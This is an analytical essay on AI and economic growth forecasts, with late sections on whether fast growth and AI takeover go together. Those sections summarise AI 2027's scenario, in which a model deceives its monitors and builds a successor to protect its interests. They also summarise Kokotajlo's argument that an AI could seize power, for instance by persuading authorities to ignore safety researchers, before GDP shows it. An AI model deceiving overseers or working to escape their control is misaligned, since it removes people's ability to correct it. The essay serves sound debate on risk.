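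Byrnes also argues that two standard lessons of economics imply runaway growth when they apply to the same thing. When a population grows, wages don't stay low forever, because the additional people find new things to do. When demand for a manufactured product grows, factories expand and the product usually gets cheaper. An AI worker would also be a manufactured product. As long as AI workers earned more than they cost, companies would make more of them, and the additional ones would find new work while becoming cheaper to make.

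This is a fair criticism of models based on past automation, such as Jones and Tonetti's, in which machines take over one task at a time. It is less fair to economics as a whole, since Trammell and Korinek are economists and their review covers this kind of feedback loop. The surveys also don't fit very well with Byrnes's explanation that economics training keeps people from foreseeing explosive growth. Most AI experts presumably have no economics degree, yet their median growth forecast is in single digits even assuming rapid progress.

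The comparison with immigrants also has limits, and Moll and Imas reject the idea that AI would be like a million new workers. An immigrant nurse can start quickly because hospitals have already designed the job for a person with hands, a licence and legal responsibility for mistakes. Even so, a foreign doctor may wait years for permission to practise. AI that met Byrnes's definition could overcome some of these obstacles by itself, but it would still need someone else to license it.

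Moll and Imas suspect that people inside AI companies expect such fast growth because they assume the rest of the economy will change as quickly as their own surroundings. An engineer's work at an AI company is almost ideal for AI because it is already on a computer, tests quickly show whether a program runs, and nobody needs a permit to change it. If AI finishes a week's programming in an afternoon, growth of 15 percent may not seem like much. But software is a small part of the economy, and the engineer may rarely see how a building site or a nursing home works.

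The explanation is plausible, but it applies to economists too. An economist who mostly sees colleagues use AI to tidy up their writing may underestimate what the same models do in a software company. Moll and Imas also mention wishful thinking and the appeal of elegant growth theory. That theory presumably appeals to economists at least as much as to engineers, since economists invented it.

The economist who had argued the sceptical side against Besiroglu in 2023 gave a less accusatory explanation in Asterisk. He thinks both sides' arguments are weak, and that people are right not to change their minds much in response. Jones and Tonetti's model, for example, produces ordinary growth under some assumptions and explosive growth under others, so it can support either side's view. People's beliefs about AI then depend mostly on what they have come to expect from a lifetime of other evidence.

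After its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 22 people with very different views on AI and had them study each other's arguments for 20 to 80 hours over two months. Their forecasts didn't converge, even though they had to summarise the opposing case well enough to satisfy the people who held it.

This isn't necessarily stubbornness, because under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, two people can reason correctly from the same evidence and still disagree widely for years. Suppose a superforecaster and an AI expert hold their groups' final probabilities of very fast growth, 2.5 and 25 percent, and both learn of something that is twice as likely if such growth is coming as if it isn't. The superforecaster's probability should rise to about 5 percent and the AI expert's to 40 percent. The evidence would have to be 13 times as likely if such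 growth is coming to raise the superforecaster's probability to 25 percent. But their starting probabilities are also beliefs about the world, and at least one of them is badly wrong.

### Incentives and track records

People at AI companies often own shares in them, and believing that their work will transform the world probably makes the long hours easier to justify. Economists, by contrast, have an incentive to stay close to the consensus. An economist who wrongly forecasts 2.5 percent growth will be wrong along with most colleagues, but a wrong forecast of 20 percent could be embarrassing for the rest of a career. This should make economists' public forecasts more alike than their private views, although it is hard to measure by how much.

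Funding doesn't reliably predict what researchers find. Karger and colleagues had a grant from Open Philanthropy, for which Davidson wrote his report on explosive growth. Two of their co-authors, Philip Trammell and Basil Halperin, have also modelled such growth. Yet no group's median forecast in their survey came close to 30 percent growth.

Track records are more informative, but different people have better records on different questions. AI experts have mostly predicted AI's abilities better than the sceptics have. Caplan, for example, expects to lose his bet about exams. But AI researchers have been wrong about what happens after AI learns to do something, as Hinton was about radiologists.

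Superforecasters have the best-documented forecasting record. Most of those in the Karger survey had finished in the top 2 percent for accuracy in a year of a large forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence research agency. Their growth forecast for the late 2040s, assuming rapid AI progress, lies between the economists' and the AI experts'. But they earned their reputation on geopolitical questions, and in Todd's comparison they underestimated AI progress more than AI experts did.

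A sensible forecaster might therefore rely on AI researchers to predict what AI will be able to do and on economists to predict how slowly the economy will respond. This approach would favour a growth forecast somewhat above the economists' median, because economists and AI experts gave rapid progress similar odds and both may have set them too low. It is less useful for estimating the chance of explosive growth. No rich country at the technological frontier has grown by 10 percent a year for a decade, so neither group has been able to show that it can predict such growth.

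## What the economic data show so far

For 2026, most of the competing forecasts imply roughly the same growth. They move apart only towards the end of the decade:

| Forecast | Annual growth | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 points of TFP more than without AI | Ten years from 2024 |
| Karger and colleagues, typical economist and typical AI expert | 2.5% | 2025 to 2029 |
| Jones and Tonetti, slow simulation | Just over 2% | 2030 |
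| Jones and Tonetti, fast simulation | More than 6% | 2030 |
| Moll and Imas | 4 to 5% | Next 10 to 15 years |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest scenario | 2.4% | 2029 |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial scenario | 5.4% | 2029 |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario | 15.4% | 2029 |
| Epoch AI, default simulation of the world economy | 23% | 2027 |

Only the last of these is close to a test, and it has more or less failed already, because the world invested far less in AI in 2025 than it does in the simulation. The three scenarios by Korinek and colleagues hardly differ before 2028.

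The lowest forecasts may never be testable with GDP figures. Suppose growth varies by about two percentage points from year to year for reasons unrelated to AI. Averaging over ten years still leaves an uncertainty of about 0.6 points, so a decade of data couldn't distinguish Acemoglu's forecast of 0.07 points from zero, or separate it very clearly from half a point.

### Growth and productivity in 2026

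American GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Output rose by 1.1 percent in three months, as IANS's *US revises third-quarter growth up to 4.3 pc* (2026) explains, and the annual rate shows how much it would grow if that pace continued for a year. The Bureau's measure of total income, which should in principle equal GDP, rose at an annual rate of 4.4 percent, so the fast growth is probably real.

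One strong quarter may not mean much, because quarterly growth varies a lot. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP Price Index* (2026) page lists GDP growth of 4.4 percent for the third quarter of 2025 and 0.5 percent for the fourth. A chart in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) shows 0.2 percent for the fourth quarter after revisions. Growth was 2.5 percent and 2.2 percent in the first two quarters of 2026. Over the year to the third quarter, the economy therefore grew by about 2.3 percent. The average since 1947 is 3.1 percent, according to Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), although the workforce grew faster for much of that time.

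Output per hour is a better guide to whether AI is making work more productive. It was 2.1 percent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That growth rate is at the low end of its range over the past two years and below the 2.5 percent a year that Jones gives for 1948 to 2013. In the third quarter alone, output per hour grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent, but only 0.3 percent in manufacturing, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). The government has since raised its estimate of GDP growth by 0.9 points, so the yearly productivity figure will probably go up by a few tenths.

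The OECD's economists estimate that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to annual American productivity growth over a decade. If output per hour would have grown by 1.5 percent without AI, their range implies growth of 1.9 to 2.8 percent. The actual figure of 2.1 percent is consistent with that estimate, but also with AI having added nothing to growth.

### Workers' share of income

Workers are getting a smaller share of what the economy produces. Their share of business output was at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in the second quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). Commerce Department data, which cover the whole economy, put employees' pay and benefits at 49.6 percent of income in the third quarter (Main Street Independent, *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter*, 2026). On that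 measure, 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers receive less than half.

Labour's share of income has fallen because pay hasn't kept up with output per hour. In the second quarter, hourly pay adjusted for inflation was 0.1 percent lower than a year earlier, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) reported, while output per hour kept rising. It's less clear how much AI contributed. Machines that replace workers should lower labour's share, and in the extreme scenario by Korinek and colleagues it falls by 15 percentage points by 2030. But the share was falling long before chatbots existed, and higher profits for any other reason also lower it.

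There is no sign of mass replacement of workers in the unemployment data. The unemployment rate was 4.0 percent in November 2026, although employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). Amodei's warning of 10 to 20 percent unemployment covers the period up to 2030, so it could still come true. If companies were using AI instead of new employees, one would expect the economy to grow while hiring stalls, as it has, but high interest rates and lower immigration can also slow hiring.

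### Building data centres and using AI

AI can raise GDP when companies build data centres, which count as investment as soon as the work is done, and when companies use AI to produce more with the same employees. The forecasts by Acemoglu, Jones and the OECD are about the gains from using AI, but construction could raise GDP for several years even if the finished data centres turned out to be nearly worthless.

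A building boom also has to keep getting bigger to keep adding to growth. If spending on data centres rises from 2 to 3 percent of GDP in a year, it can add as much as one percentage point to that year's growth. If it then stays at 3 percent, it adds almost nothing the following year.

The boom was still growing in the third quarter. In the government's first estimate, investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4 percent and software investment at 9.6 percent (Rainey 2026, *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*). Housing investment fell at a rate of 3.3 percent, partly because data centres displaced home building. Some of the boom's contribution to GDP therefore replaced work that builders would otherwise have done on houses.

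Imported chips complicate the sum further. Statisticians calculate GDP as

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a data centre in America, including $6 billion on chips and servers from Asia. Investment rises by $10 billion and imports by $6 billion, so American GDP rises by only $4 billion. Imports are subtracted because the investment figure includes goods produced abroad, not because imports make the country poorer.

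牛 (2026) reports in *美国三季度GDP增速大幅上修至4.3% AI投资成经济增长核心引擎* that trade took 3.2 percentage points off third-quarter growth, with imports accounting for about 2.6 of them. Those imports include cars, clothes and everything else Americans buy abroad, so we can't simply subtract the 2.6 points from AI investment's contribution. Econbrowser concludes only that AI investment's net contribution was more modest than the investment figures suggest. The same problem affects a popular measure of underlying demand, which rose at a rate of 5.8 percent. It combines consumer spending and private investment without deducting imports, so it counts a chip from Taiwan in full.

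Real investment in software also depends on prices, because statisticians calculate it by dividing what companies spend by a price index. If spending rises 10 percent, real investment grows by about 8 percent when the index rises 2 percent, and by about 12 percent when the index falls 2 percent. IANS reports that software accounted for much of the upward revision to investment, mainly because the government had revised its price data. For the economy as a whole, the revision raised growth by 0.9 percentage points after inflation and 0.6 points in current dollars. About a third of the extra growth therefore came from lower estimates of inflation, and the rest from additional spending.

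These figures can't precisely separate the economic contribution of building AI from that of using it. The investment figures leave little doubt that building AI is contributing. Evidence of gains from using it is much weaker, because those gains should eventually raise output per hour, which grew at an ordinary rate over the past year.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

If AI is replacing people, the effect may appear in particular jobs before it changes national averages. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen looked for this effect in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), using monthly records from the payroll company ADP that cover millions of American workers. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do and tracked employment in each age group, starting before the release of ChatGPT.

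In one study, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, fell by 13 percent relative to less exposed occupations. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such decline. The study compared workers within the same company, so a company-wide hiring freeze caused by high interest rates wouldn't produce this result. A possible explanation is that AI can replace what graduates learn from books more easily than what older workers have learned on the job.

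Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) found similar declines among young workers in Denmark. They matched surveys about generative AI use with official employment records, so they could see which employers had adopted it. According to Karger and colleagues, the declines were not strongly linked to adoption. If AI were replacing young workers, the declines should have been larger at employers that used it.

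The two findings are hard, but not impossible, to reconcile. Employees often use chatbots without telling their employer, so some of the companies that appeared not to use AI probably did. Companies may also hire fewer graduates because they expect AI to improve, whether or not they use it yet. Or something else may have affected the same occupations, such as the end of the pandemic hiring spree in technology. The comparison within companies only partly rules out this last explanation, because a firm that had hired too many programmers might stop recruiting junior ones while still taking on other staff. The Danish study tests more directly whether AI is the cause, but it covers a small country and a period before agents could do long projects.

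Two other studies in the survey by Karger and colleagues also point to limited effects. Davis (2026) found that employment in highly exposed sectors had lagged behind the rest of the economy since late 2022, but that wages there hadn't fallen. Gimbel and colleagues (2025) found the overall mix of occupations broadly stable.

Even if AI caused the whole 13 percent decline, the effect on the economy would be small. If people aged 22 to 25 hold 8 percent of all jobs, and a third of those jobs are in the most exposed occupations, a 13 percent decline would eliminate about 0.35 percent of all jobs. That loss would matter a great deal to the graduates affected. For the growth debate, the decline would mainly be evidence that companies can replace people with AI within two or three years, faster than factories replaced their steam engines.

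### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Explosive growth from automated research would probably begin inside AI companies, where it could continue for some time without visibly affecting GDP.

AI's ability to do paid work has improved fast. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent initially scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its model Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

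Believers in explosive growth ask for this kind of evidence because it covers whole projects instead of single tasks. But a client who can't predict which six out of ten projects will fail still has to check all of them. Progress can also be rapid without automated researchers, as it was in computing for decades.

A more direct sign is the record of pretraining loss that OpenAI published in November 2026. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, calculated that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. According to standard scaling laws, each further improvement takes a larger multiple of computing power, so progress should have slowed.

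Something has clearly changed at OpenAI. AI that contributes to research is a natural explanation, but a discovery by human researchers or a jump in computing power could also speed up progress for a while. The figures also come from one company and one kind of text, and a model that predicts code much better won't necessarily be much better at running a warehouse.

Google DeepMind has given two different accounts of its progress. In October 2026, Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reported that the company saw no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of AI capabilities had risen steadily, and about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment in the organisation. In an interview published on 29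 November, Google DeepMind executive Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International.

The October figures help explain why automated coding can have so little effect on the pace of research. If 12 percent of changes need no human and the rest take as much human time as before, the same staff can make about 14 percent more changes. The real gain is presumably larger, because AI also saves time on the other 88 percent. But this speeds up only the programming, and experiments still have to wait for chips.

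Both accounts could be true. The lab released several models that autumn, and its methods may have improved in the meantime. Kavukcuoglu may also have meant only that AI helps to build its successors, which is a much weaker claim than that progress accelerates by itself. The October report deserves somewhat more weight because it included measurements. But a company that saw no speed-up in October could see one in December, and Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the feedback was already more than half as strong as it would need to be for progress to accelerate by itself.

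### What interest rates suggest

Investors have a lot of money at stake in future growth. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish have argued since 2023, most fully in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, that long-term real interest rates (the returns on loans after inflation) would be much higher if investors expected explosive growth.

People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save and more reason to borrow. With fewer lenders and more borrowers, interest rates rise. The standard equation for this is

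r = ρ + γ × g

where r is the real interest rate, g is the expected growth of consumption per person, ρ is people's impatience, and γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to them as they get richer. If ρ is 1 percent and γ is 1, growth of 2 percent a year goes with a real rate of 3 percent, and growth of 30 percent with a real rate of about 31. Expecting a catastrophe has a similar effect, because nobody saves for a future they don't expect to see. Chow and co-authors support the theory with data from many countries, in which real rates tend to be higher where people expect faster growth.

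Rates in late 2026 are far below those levels. American borrowing costs have risen, and Brown thinks the central bank could raise its rate further. But the central bank is responding to inflation, which reached 3.8 percent in October, and interest that only keeps up with inflation is no higher in real terms. The best direct measure of real rates is the return on inflation-protected government bonds. In 2025, 30-year bonds of this kind paid roughly 2.5 percent above inflation, about what the equation gives for ordinary growth. Even if that return had doubled since, investors who were sure of explosive growth would still demand several times as much.

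Americans saved 4.1 percent of their disposable income in October, which is low by past standards. That is a little closer to what the theory predicts for people who expect to get rich, but rising share prices or expensive fuel could explain it just as well.

Interest rates are much weaker evidence of whether investors consider explosive growth merely possible. A bond that pays $100 in 30 years is worth almost nothing to people who will be very rich by then. If investors see a one in ten chance of such wealth, they will pay about 10 percent less for the bond. Spread over 30 years, that raises the interest rate by only about 0.35 percentage points. The effects of government debt and inflation could easily mask such a small increase. A fifty-fifty chance would raise the rate by about 2.3 points. Today's rates are therefore good evidence that investors don't take explosive growth for granted,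 but they are compatible with the one in ten chance that Davidson's estimates imply.

Some economists also doubt that good news about AI would raise interest rates. Someone who expects AI to take their job will want to save more, even if the economy as a whole gets richer. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), studied US bond yields around major model releases in 2023 and 2024 and found that long-term yields fell on average, including those on inflation-protected bonds. Under the standard model, this means investors either lowered their growth expectations or considered extreme outcomes less likely. But the model may also leave out something important, such as the fear of losing one's income.

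Investors can also be wrong. Most have no special knowledge of AI, and those who do can't easily correct the price. A hedge fund that bets on higher interest rates in the 2030s may have to survive years of losses first, and if it wins, its clients may already be so rich that the extra money hardly matters to them.

### How fast growth could still be coming

Professional forecasters expect growth to slow again. Chinn (2026), in *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”*, reports growth estimates of 2.9 percent for the fourth quarter of 2026, based on early data. In a survey he describes in *November Survey of Professional Forecasters on GDP Growth*, forecasters expect the economy to keep growing, with little risk of contraction.

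These forecasts and the data rule out the claim that AI is already adding several percentage points a year to American growth. They also count against predictions of explosive growth by 2026, and they make a jump to 23 percent in 2027 extremely unlikely.

The data so far are much weaker evidence about the 2030s. If AI adds 0.2 points to growth in 2026 and its contribution doubles every year, it would add 0.4 points in 2027 and 0.8 in 2028, which would be hard to distinguish from the usual ups and downs. By 2030 it would add 3.2 points, and by 2032 nearly 13, enough for total growth of about 15 percent. The contribution may not keep doubling, and in most models weak links would slow it well before then. But until about 2029, the same GDP figures could be consistent with forecasts of either 15 percent or 2.5 percent growth in 2032.

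## Whether the split matches the one over AI takeover

Some of the people who predict the fastest growth also fear an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain power that people can't take back. Some of those who expect slow change think people will stay in control without much difficulty. The disagreements over growth and takeover overlap mainly because both depend on how soon AI will be able to do everything people can. But people can consistently expect fast growth without a takeover, or a takeover without fast growth beforehand, so ordinary GDP figures aren't necessarily reassuring about takeover.

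### Two visions from April 2025

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a month-by-month story about OpenBrain, a fictional American company that automates AI research. At first, OpenBrain's algorithms improve 50 percent faster with AI assistants than without them. By March 2027 the company is running 200,000 copies of a model that programs better than any person. Together they do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed. The algorithms still improve only four times as fast as they would without AI, because research needs more than programming.

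Later models do the rest of the research too. One of them deceives the people who monitor it and designs a successor to protect its interests. In the story, December 2027 is probably the last month in which people could have kept control. GDP is "ballooning" by then, but growth becomes "stratospheric" only in 2028, after the public gets access to the successor. By the end of that year, new factories make a million robots a month.

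On its own, this robot economy would double in about a year. Kokotajlo and colleagues point out that a modern car factory already produces its own weight in cars in less time. In the story, growth speeds up roughly 30-fold over a few years, so an economy that used to double every 20 years would double about every eight months. In an alternative ending, OpenBrain slows down and people stay in charge of the AI.

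Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, both computer scientists, set out the opposing view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform the economy over decades. Researchers have to invent new methods, companies have to turn them into products, and people and organisations then have to adopt the products and adapt to them. Each stage has its own speed limit. Narayanan and Kapoor give no growth rate, but they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which they also call normal technologies. They expect people to remain in control, with more and more jobs consisting of supervising AI, and they think this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs.

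### Why the two questions seem to go together

In *AI 2027*, the growth and the takeover both result from automated research, which leads to AI that can design better robots than any engineer and outwit any official. Someone who doubts that AI can automate its own development therefore has a reason to doubt both.

Narayanan and Kapoor likewise argue that slow diffusion delays both the benefits and the risks of AI, because both arise when people deploy it rather than when they develop it. If hospitals take ten years to let AI make diagnoses, patients wait ten years for the benefits, but doctors can use that time to discover what goes wrong.

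However, in a September 2025 guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor describe their arguments about the economy and safety as largely different. Their economic argument is that better AI won't by itself overcome the obstacles to adoption. Their safety argument is that people can control AI systems even without aligning them with human values. They consider it coherent to accept one argument and reject the other.

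The same guide warns that people who look for a middle ground between *AI 2027* and the normal-technology view may end up contradicting themselves. Someone can still accept only one of the arguments without contradiction, for example by believing that hospitals will adopt AI slowly while doubting that a company can control a model it hasn't managed to align. It would be much harder to believe both that every industry will adopt AI slowly and that a superintelligence will soon overcome every obstacle.

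### Who expects what

If the two disagreements matched, the people who worry about losing control would be exactly those who expect fast growth. The two texts fit this pattern, and so does Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In October 2026, he suggested that American output could rise from about $30 trillion to $44 trillion by 2030, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Co-Founder Claims AI Could Add Trillions To U.S. GDP* (2026). Over four years, that is about 10 percent a year. In May, Clark had written in *Import AI 458* (2026) that only "hubris or insanity" could make someone think building AI was without risk. He also thought continued success would make AI more likely to become independent.

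Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu don't fit the pattern. They wrote one of the main papers on explosive growth and later founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work. The host of Dwarkesh Podcast introduces them in *AGI is still 30 years away* as convinced that explosive growth will come. But they consider a sudden explosion in AI's intelligence implausible and reject framing the problem as one of alignment. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), they and Matthew Barnett, who has bet on explosive growth, reply to critics who believe their work will destroy the world.

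Their combination of views is consistent. In growth models, output explodes because machines can build more machines, and this doesn't depend on one system becoming far more intelligent than everyone else. A world with billions of robots, owned by thousands of competing companies, could grow by 30 percent a year without any of them being able to seize power, though that doesn't show it would be safe. Mechanize also has a commercial interest in the view that automating all work is a good idea, just as companies that sell cautious AI have an interest in the opposite view.

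People who expect slow growth but greatly fear losing control are harder to find. Charles Jones comes closest. He expects weak links to delay AI's economic benefits but adds that they "may actually speed up the risks". Production needs every link to work, so breaking one can be enough to stop it, as when a hacker shuts down a bank without knowing how to run one.

In the task equation used earlier, with an elasticity of substitution of one half, unlimited software raised output by only 2 percent. On the same assumptions, an attack that disabled nine tenths of the software would lower output by 15 percent for as long as the outage lasted. A model that is superhuman only at programming could therefore lower output far more than it could raise it.

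Jones's examples involve a criminal who uses AI to hack the financial system or a virology lab. This is misuse, which could do great harm even if people kept control of AI. But weak links would be just as vulnerable to an AI system that attacked without human instructions, so his argument could also apply to takeover.

| | More concern about losing control | Less concern about losing control |
|---|---|---|
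| **Faster growth** | Kokotajlo and colleagues; Clark | Barnett and colleagues |
| **Slower growth** | Jones, if misuse counts | Narayanan and Kapoor |

The table omits Benjamin Moll and Alex Imas because their views on growth don't show how much they fear a takeover. They think AI's capabilities are already exploding, and link to OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. They do worry about cyber incidents, but as a threat to economic output.

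Sorting people into "faster" and "slower" also hides a disagreement about dates. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Erdil's median estimate for when American growth will exceed 5 percent is between 2055 and 2060. Moll and Imas, who argue against double-digit growth, expect 4 to 5 percent within 15 years. If the table covered only the next 15 years, Erdil would belong with Narayanan and Kapoor, and the two disagreements would match better than they do when the question is how fast AI could eventually make the economy grow.

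### Losing control before GDP moves

In December 2020, more than four years before *AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* that economic growth is a poor warning sign of takeover. He thinks the point of no return, his term for when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI, could easily come years before growth speeds up.

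Kokotajlo reasons that both events would be effects of better AI. Each requires certain abilities and would follow them after some delay. Anyone claiming that the events would happen together would have to show that the abilities are closely related and the delays similar, and he sees no good reason to expect that.

Economic transformation and AI takeover differ in cost and speed. An AI system that costs $1 million a day, or $365 million a year, is too expensive to replace office workers, but it could be a bargain as the secret strategist of a political faction. To speed up the whole economy, companies have to design new products, test them and build factories, but a takeover could be faster, as when Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. An AI system might not even need an army. If the main obstacle to its plans were a small group of safety researchers, it would only have to persuade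 the authorities to ignore them, and many respected people would probably already be urging the authorities to do so.

Kokotajlo also notes that by 1700 Europeans ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and controlled the oceans. World output was still following its old trend, and its growth didn't accelerate much until about 1850. Anyone using GDP to judge whether Europe was becoming dangerous would have noticed at least 150 years late.

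The analogy has weaknesses, and Kokotajlo warns against relying on it heavily. The Europeans owed much of their success in the Americas to epidemics and local allies, and estimates of world output in 1700 are rough. Their ships, forts and soldiers were also in plain view, so counting the ships in the harbour would have revealed the threat even though world GDP did not.

### Whether power has to show in the economy

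This suggests a reply to Kokotajlo. A model on a company's servers can't command an army or run a power grid until somebody connects it to them. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. If AI has to spread widely before it becomes powerful, then sales, investment and employment should change before people lose control of it.

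*AI 2027* partly supports this. By the time people lose control in the story, an attentive economist would have noticed that AI companies had grown enormously, the market for junior programmers was in turmoil, and GDP was rising fast. But the decisive step involves only a small group of people. In December 2027, OpenBrain gives its best model to cabinet members, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress, who come to depend on its advice.

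Deployment of that kind would not noticeably change GDP. If AI doubled the productivity of 10,000 senior officials who each earn $200,000 a year, statisticians might record no gain, because they mostly measure government output by its cost. Even if they counted the whole improvement, it would come to $2 billion, less than 0.01 percent of a $30 trillion economy.

Kokotajlo also considers the objection that there are many more ways to be useful than to take over the world, so growth should speed up first. He replies that faster growth might require AI to automate something like 30 percent of human tasks, which could well include enough of the tasks needed for a takeover. The 30 percent is a guess, but the reply is plausible, because language models learned programming and persuasion early, and both would help an AI system gain power. Building houses and caring for patients matter far more for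 GDP than for a takeover.

Kokotajlo accepts that a takeover could come during a growth boom, or years after one began, instead of before it. In one of his scenarios, human-level AI at first costs $10,000 for each hour of thinking, so the economy speeds up only gradually, and people lose control during that time. In another, new products take years to reach the market, and growth then jumps from 3 percent a year to 300 percent.

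He suggests the market value of leading AI companies as a better indicator than GDP. Share prices can rise years before output does, so they would give earlier warning, but also false alarms, as they did during the internet boom. To judge the risk of takeover, it may be more useful to know which decisions people have handed over to AI, and whether they can still take them back.

### Surveys and models that cover growth but not risk

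There seem to be no published survey results on whether the people who expect the fastest growth are also the ones who most fear losing control of AI. The survey by Karger and colleagues touches on this only in its written answers, where some economists listed existential risk from AI (a threat to humanity's survival or future) among the unlikely events that could dramatically change GDP growth.

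The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament asked about both growth and extinction. The AI experts considered very fast growth much more likely than the superforecasters did. They also gave a higher median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, about 3 percent compared with the superforecasters' roughly 0.4 percent. These are differences between groups, so they don't show that the same individuals expected fast growth and worried about extinction. Even the AI experts considered extinction much less likely than fast growth.

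Public appeals don't divide neatly by profession either. *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* (Görgen, 2026) describes a four-sentence statement, "We Must Act Now", that more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed in July 2026. The signatures show that members of both professions can share a sense of urgency, but not how much growth they forecast or how likely they think a takeover is.

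Growth models usually leave out the possibility of catastrophe. Korinek and colleagues compare their extreme scenario with several accounts of very fast growth, including *AI 2027*, but their model has no equivalent of the takeover in that story. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Builds Model to Predict Economy in 2030* mocked the omission, because Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had just estimated a more than 10 percent chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years.

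A model of jobs and wages can reasonably leave out human extinction, since there would be no jobs or wages to model. But the omission matters to anyone who uses such forecasts to decide how fast AI should advance. A 10 percent chance of losing everything lowers the expected size of the economy by 10 percent, about as much as losing one percentage point of growth a year for a decade, and GDP is a very poor measure of what people would lose.

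### What the two camps agree on

In November 2025, Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement by Narayanan, Kapoor and three of the people who wrote *AI 2027*. They agree that AI is a normal technology for now, and will remain one until there is "strong AGI". This means AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and cooperate at least as well as the best people, and do virtually everything people can do, faster and more cheaply. Until then, they expect people whose tasks AI takes over to move to other tasks, and industries to adopt AI gradually. That is close to what Jones and many other economists expect.

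They also agree that if companies developed and deployed strong AGI within ten years, things would not be normal at all. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view would then have failed. They don't expect this, because they think AI can reach that level only by learning from experience in the real world, which takes time. *AI 2027* predicts that strong AGI will more likely than not arrive within the decade.

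Expectations about when strong AGI will arrive explain much of the overlap between the disagreements over growth and takeover. Someone who expects it soon has a reason to expect both explosive growth and a serious risk of takeover, while someone who doesn't can dismiss both for now. Many economists instead disagree about how much very capable AI would raise growth, and an answer to that wouldn't settle whether people could control such AI.

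The statement also shows that Narayanan and Kapoor take the problem of control seriously. Both camps consider alignment unsolved and expect AI systems to keep behaving in unintended ways that tests often miss. They recommend treating every AI system as possibly misaligned, and giving none of them control over critical systems such as nuclear weapons or enough power to cause a catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor describe their view as partly a recommendation, so their confidence depends on people taking such precautions. *AI 2027* doubts that these precautions would hold against superhuman AI unless someone also solves alignment.

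Both camps think it would be dangerous if AI improved rapidly in secret, and want companies to disclose what their newest systems can do. Disclosure would help whether or not GDP gives any warning.

By the time of the statement, the three *AI 2027* forecasters had pushed back their median dates for strong AGI. Those dates were 2028, 2031 and 2031 when the story appeared, and 2030, 2033 and 2035 seven months later. All five signatories expected the world in early 2029 to look much as it did in 2025, with AI still unable to discover new science independently. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution makes the prediction about science look too cautious, at least for mathematics.

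### The missing quadrant

A year after the joint statement, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) drew their own two-by-two chart in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. One axis is how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society, and the other is how seriously they take the bottlenecks that could slow it down. The three think too few people take both seriously, and are founding a research organisation, STABL, to do so.

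They put many heads of AI companies, and some of the industry's fiercest critics, in the quadrant for people who take AI's potential seriously but not the bottlenecks. The company heads predict a century of progress within a few years, while the critics want to slow AI down because they fear what it would do. Both groups assume that a superintelligence would overcome any obstacle. The opposite quadrant is for people who treat existing professions and rules as fixed and want technology to fit around them.

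In medicine, an enthusiast might expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases soon, while a sceptic might reply that clinical trials take years however quickly AI designs the drugs. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the sceptic about the trials, but ask how to make them faster, for example by replacing some tests with computer simulations. On this view, bottlenecks are partly a matter of choice, so slow growth is less certain than a model with fixed weak links would imply.

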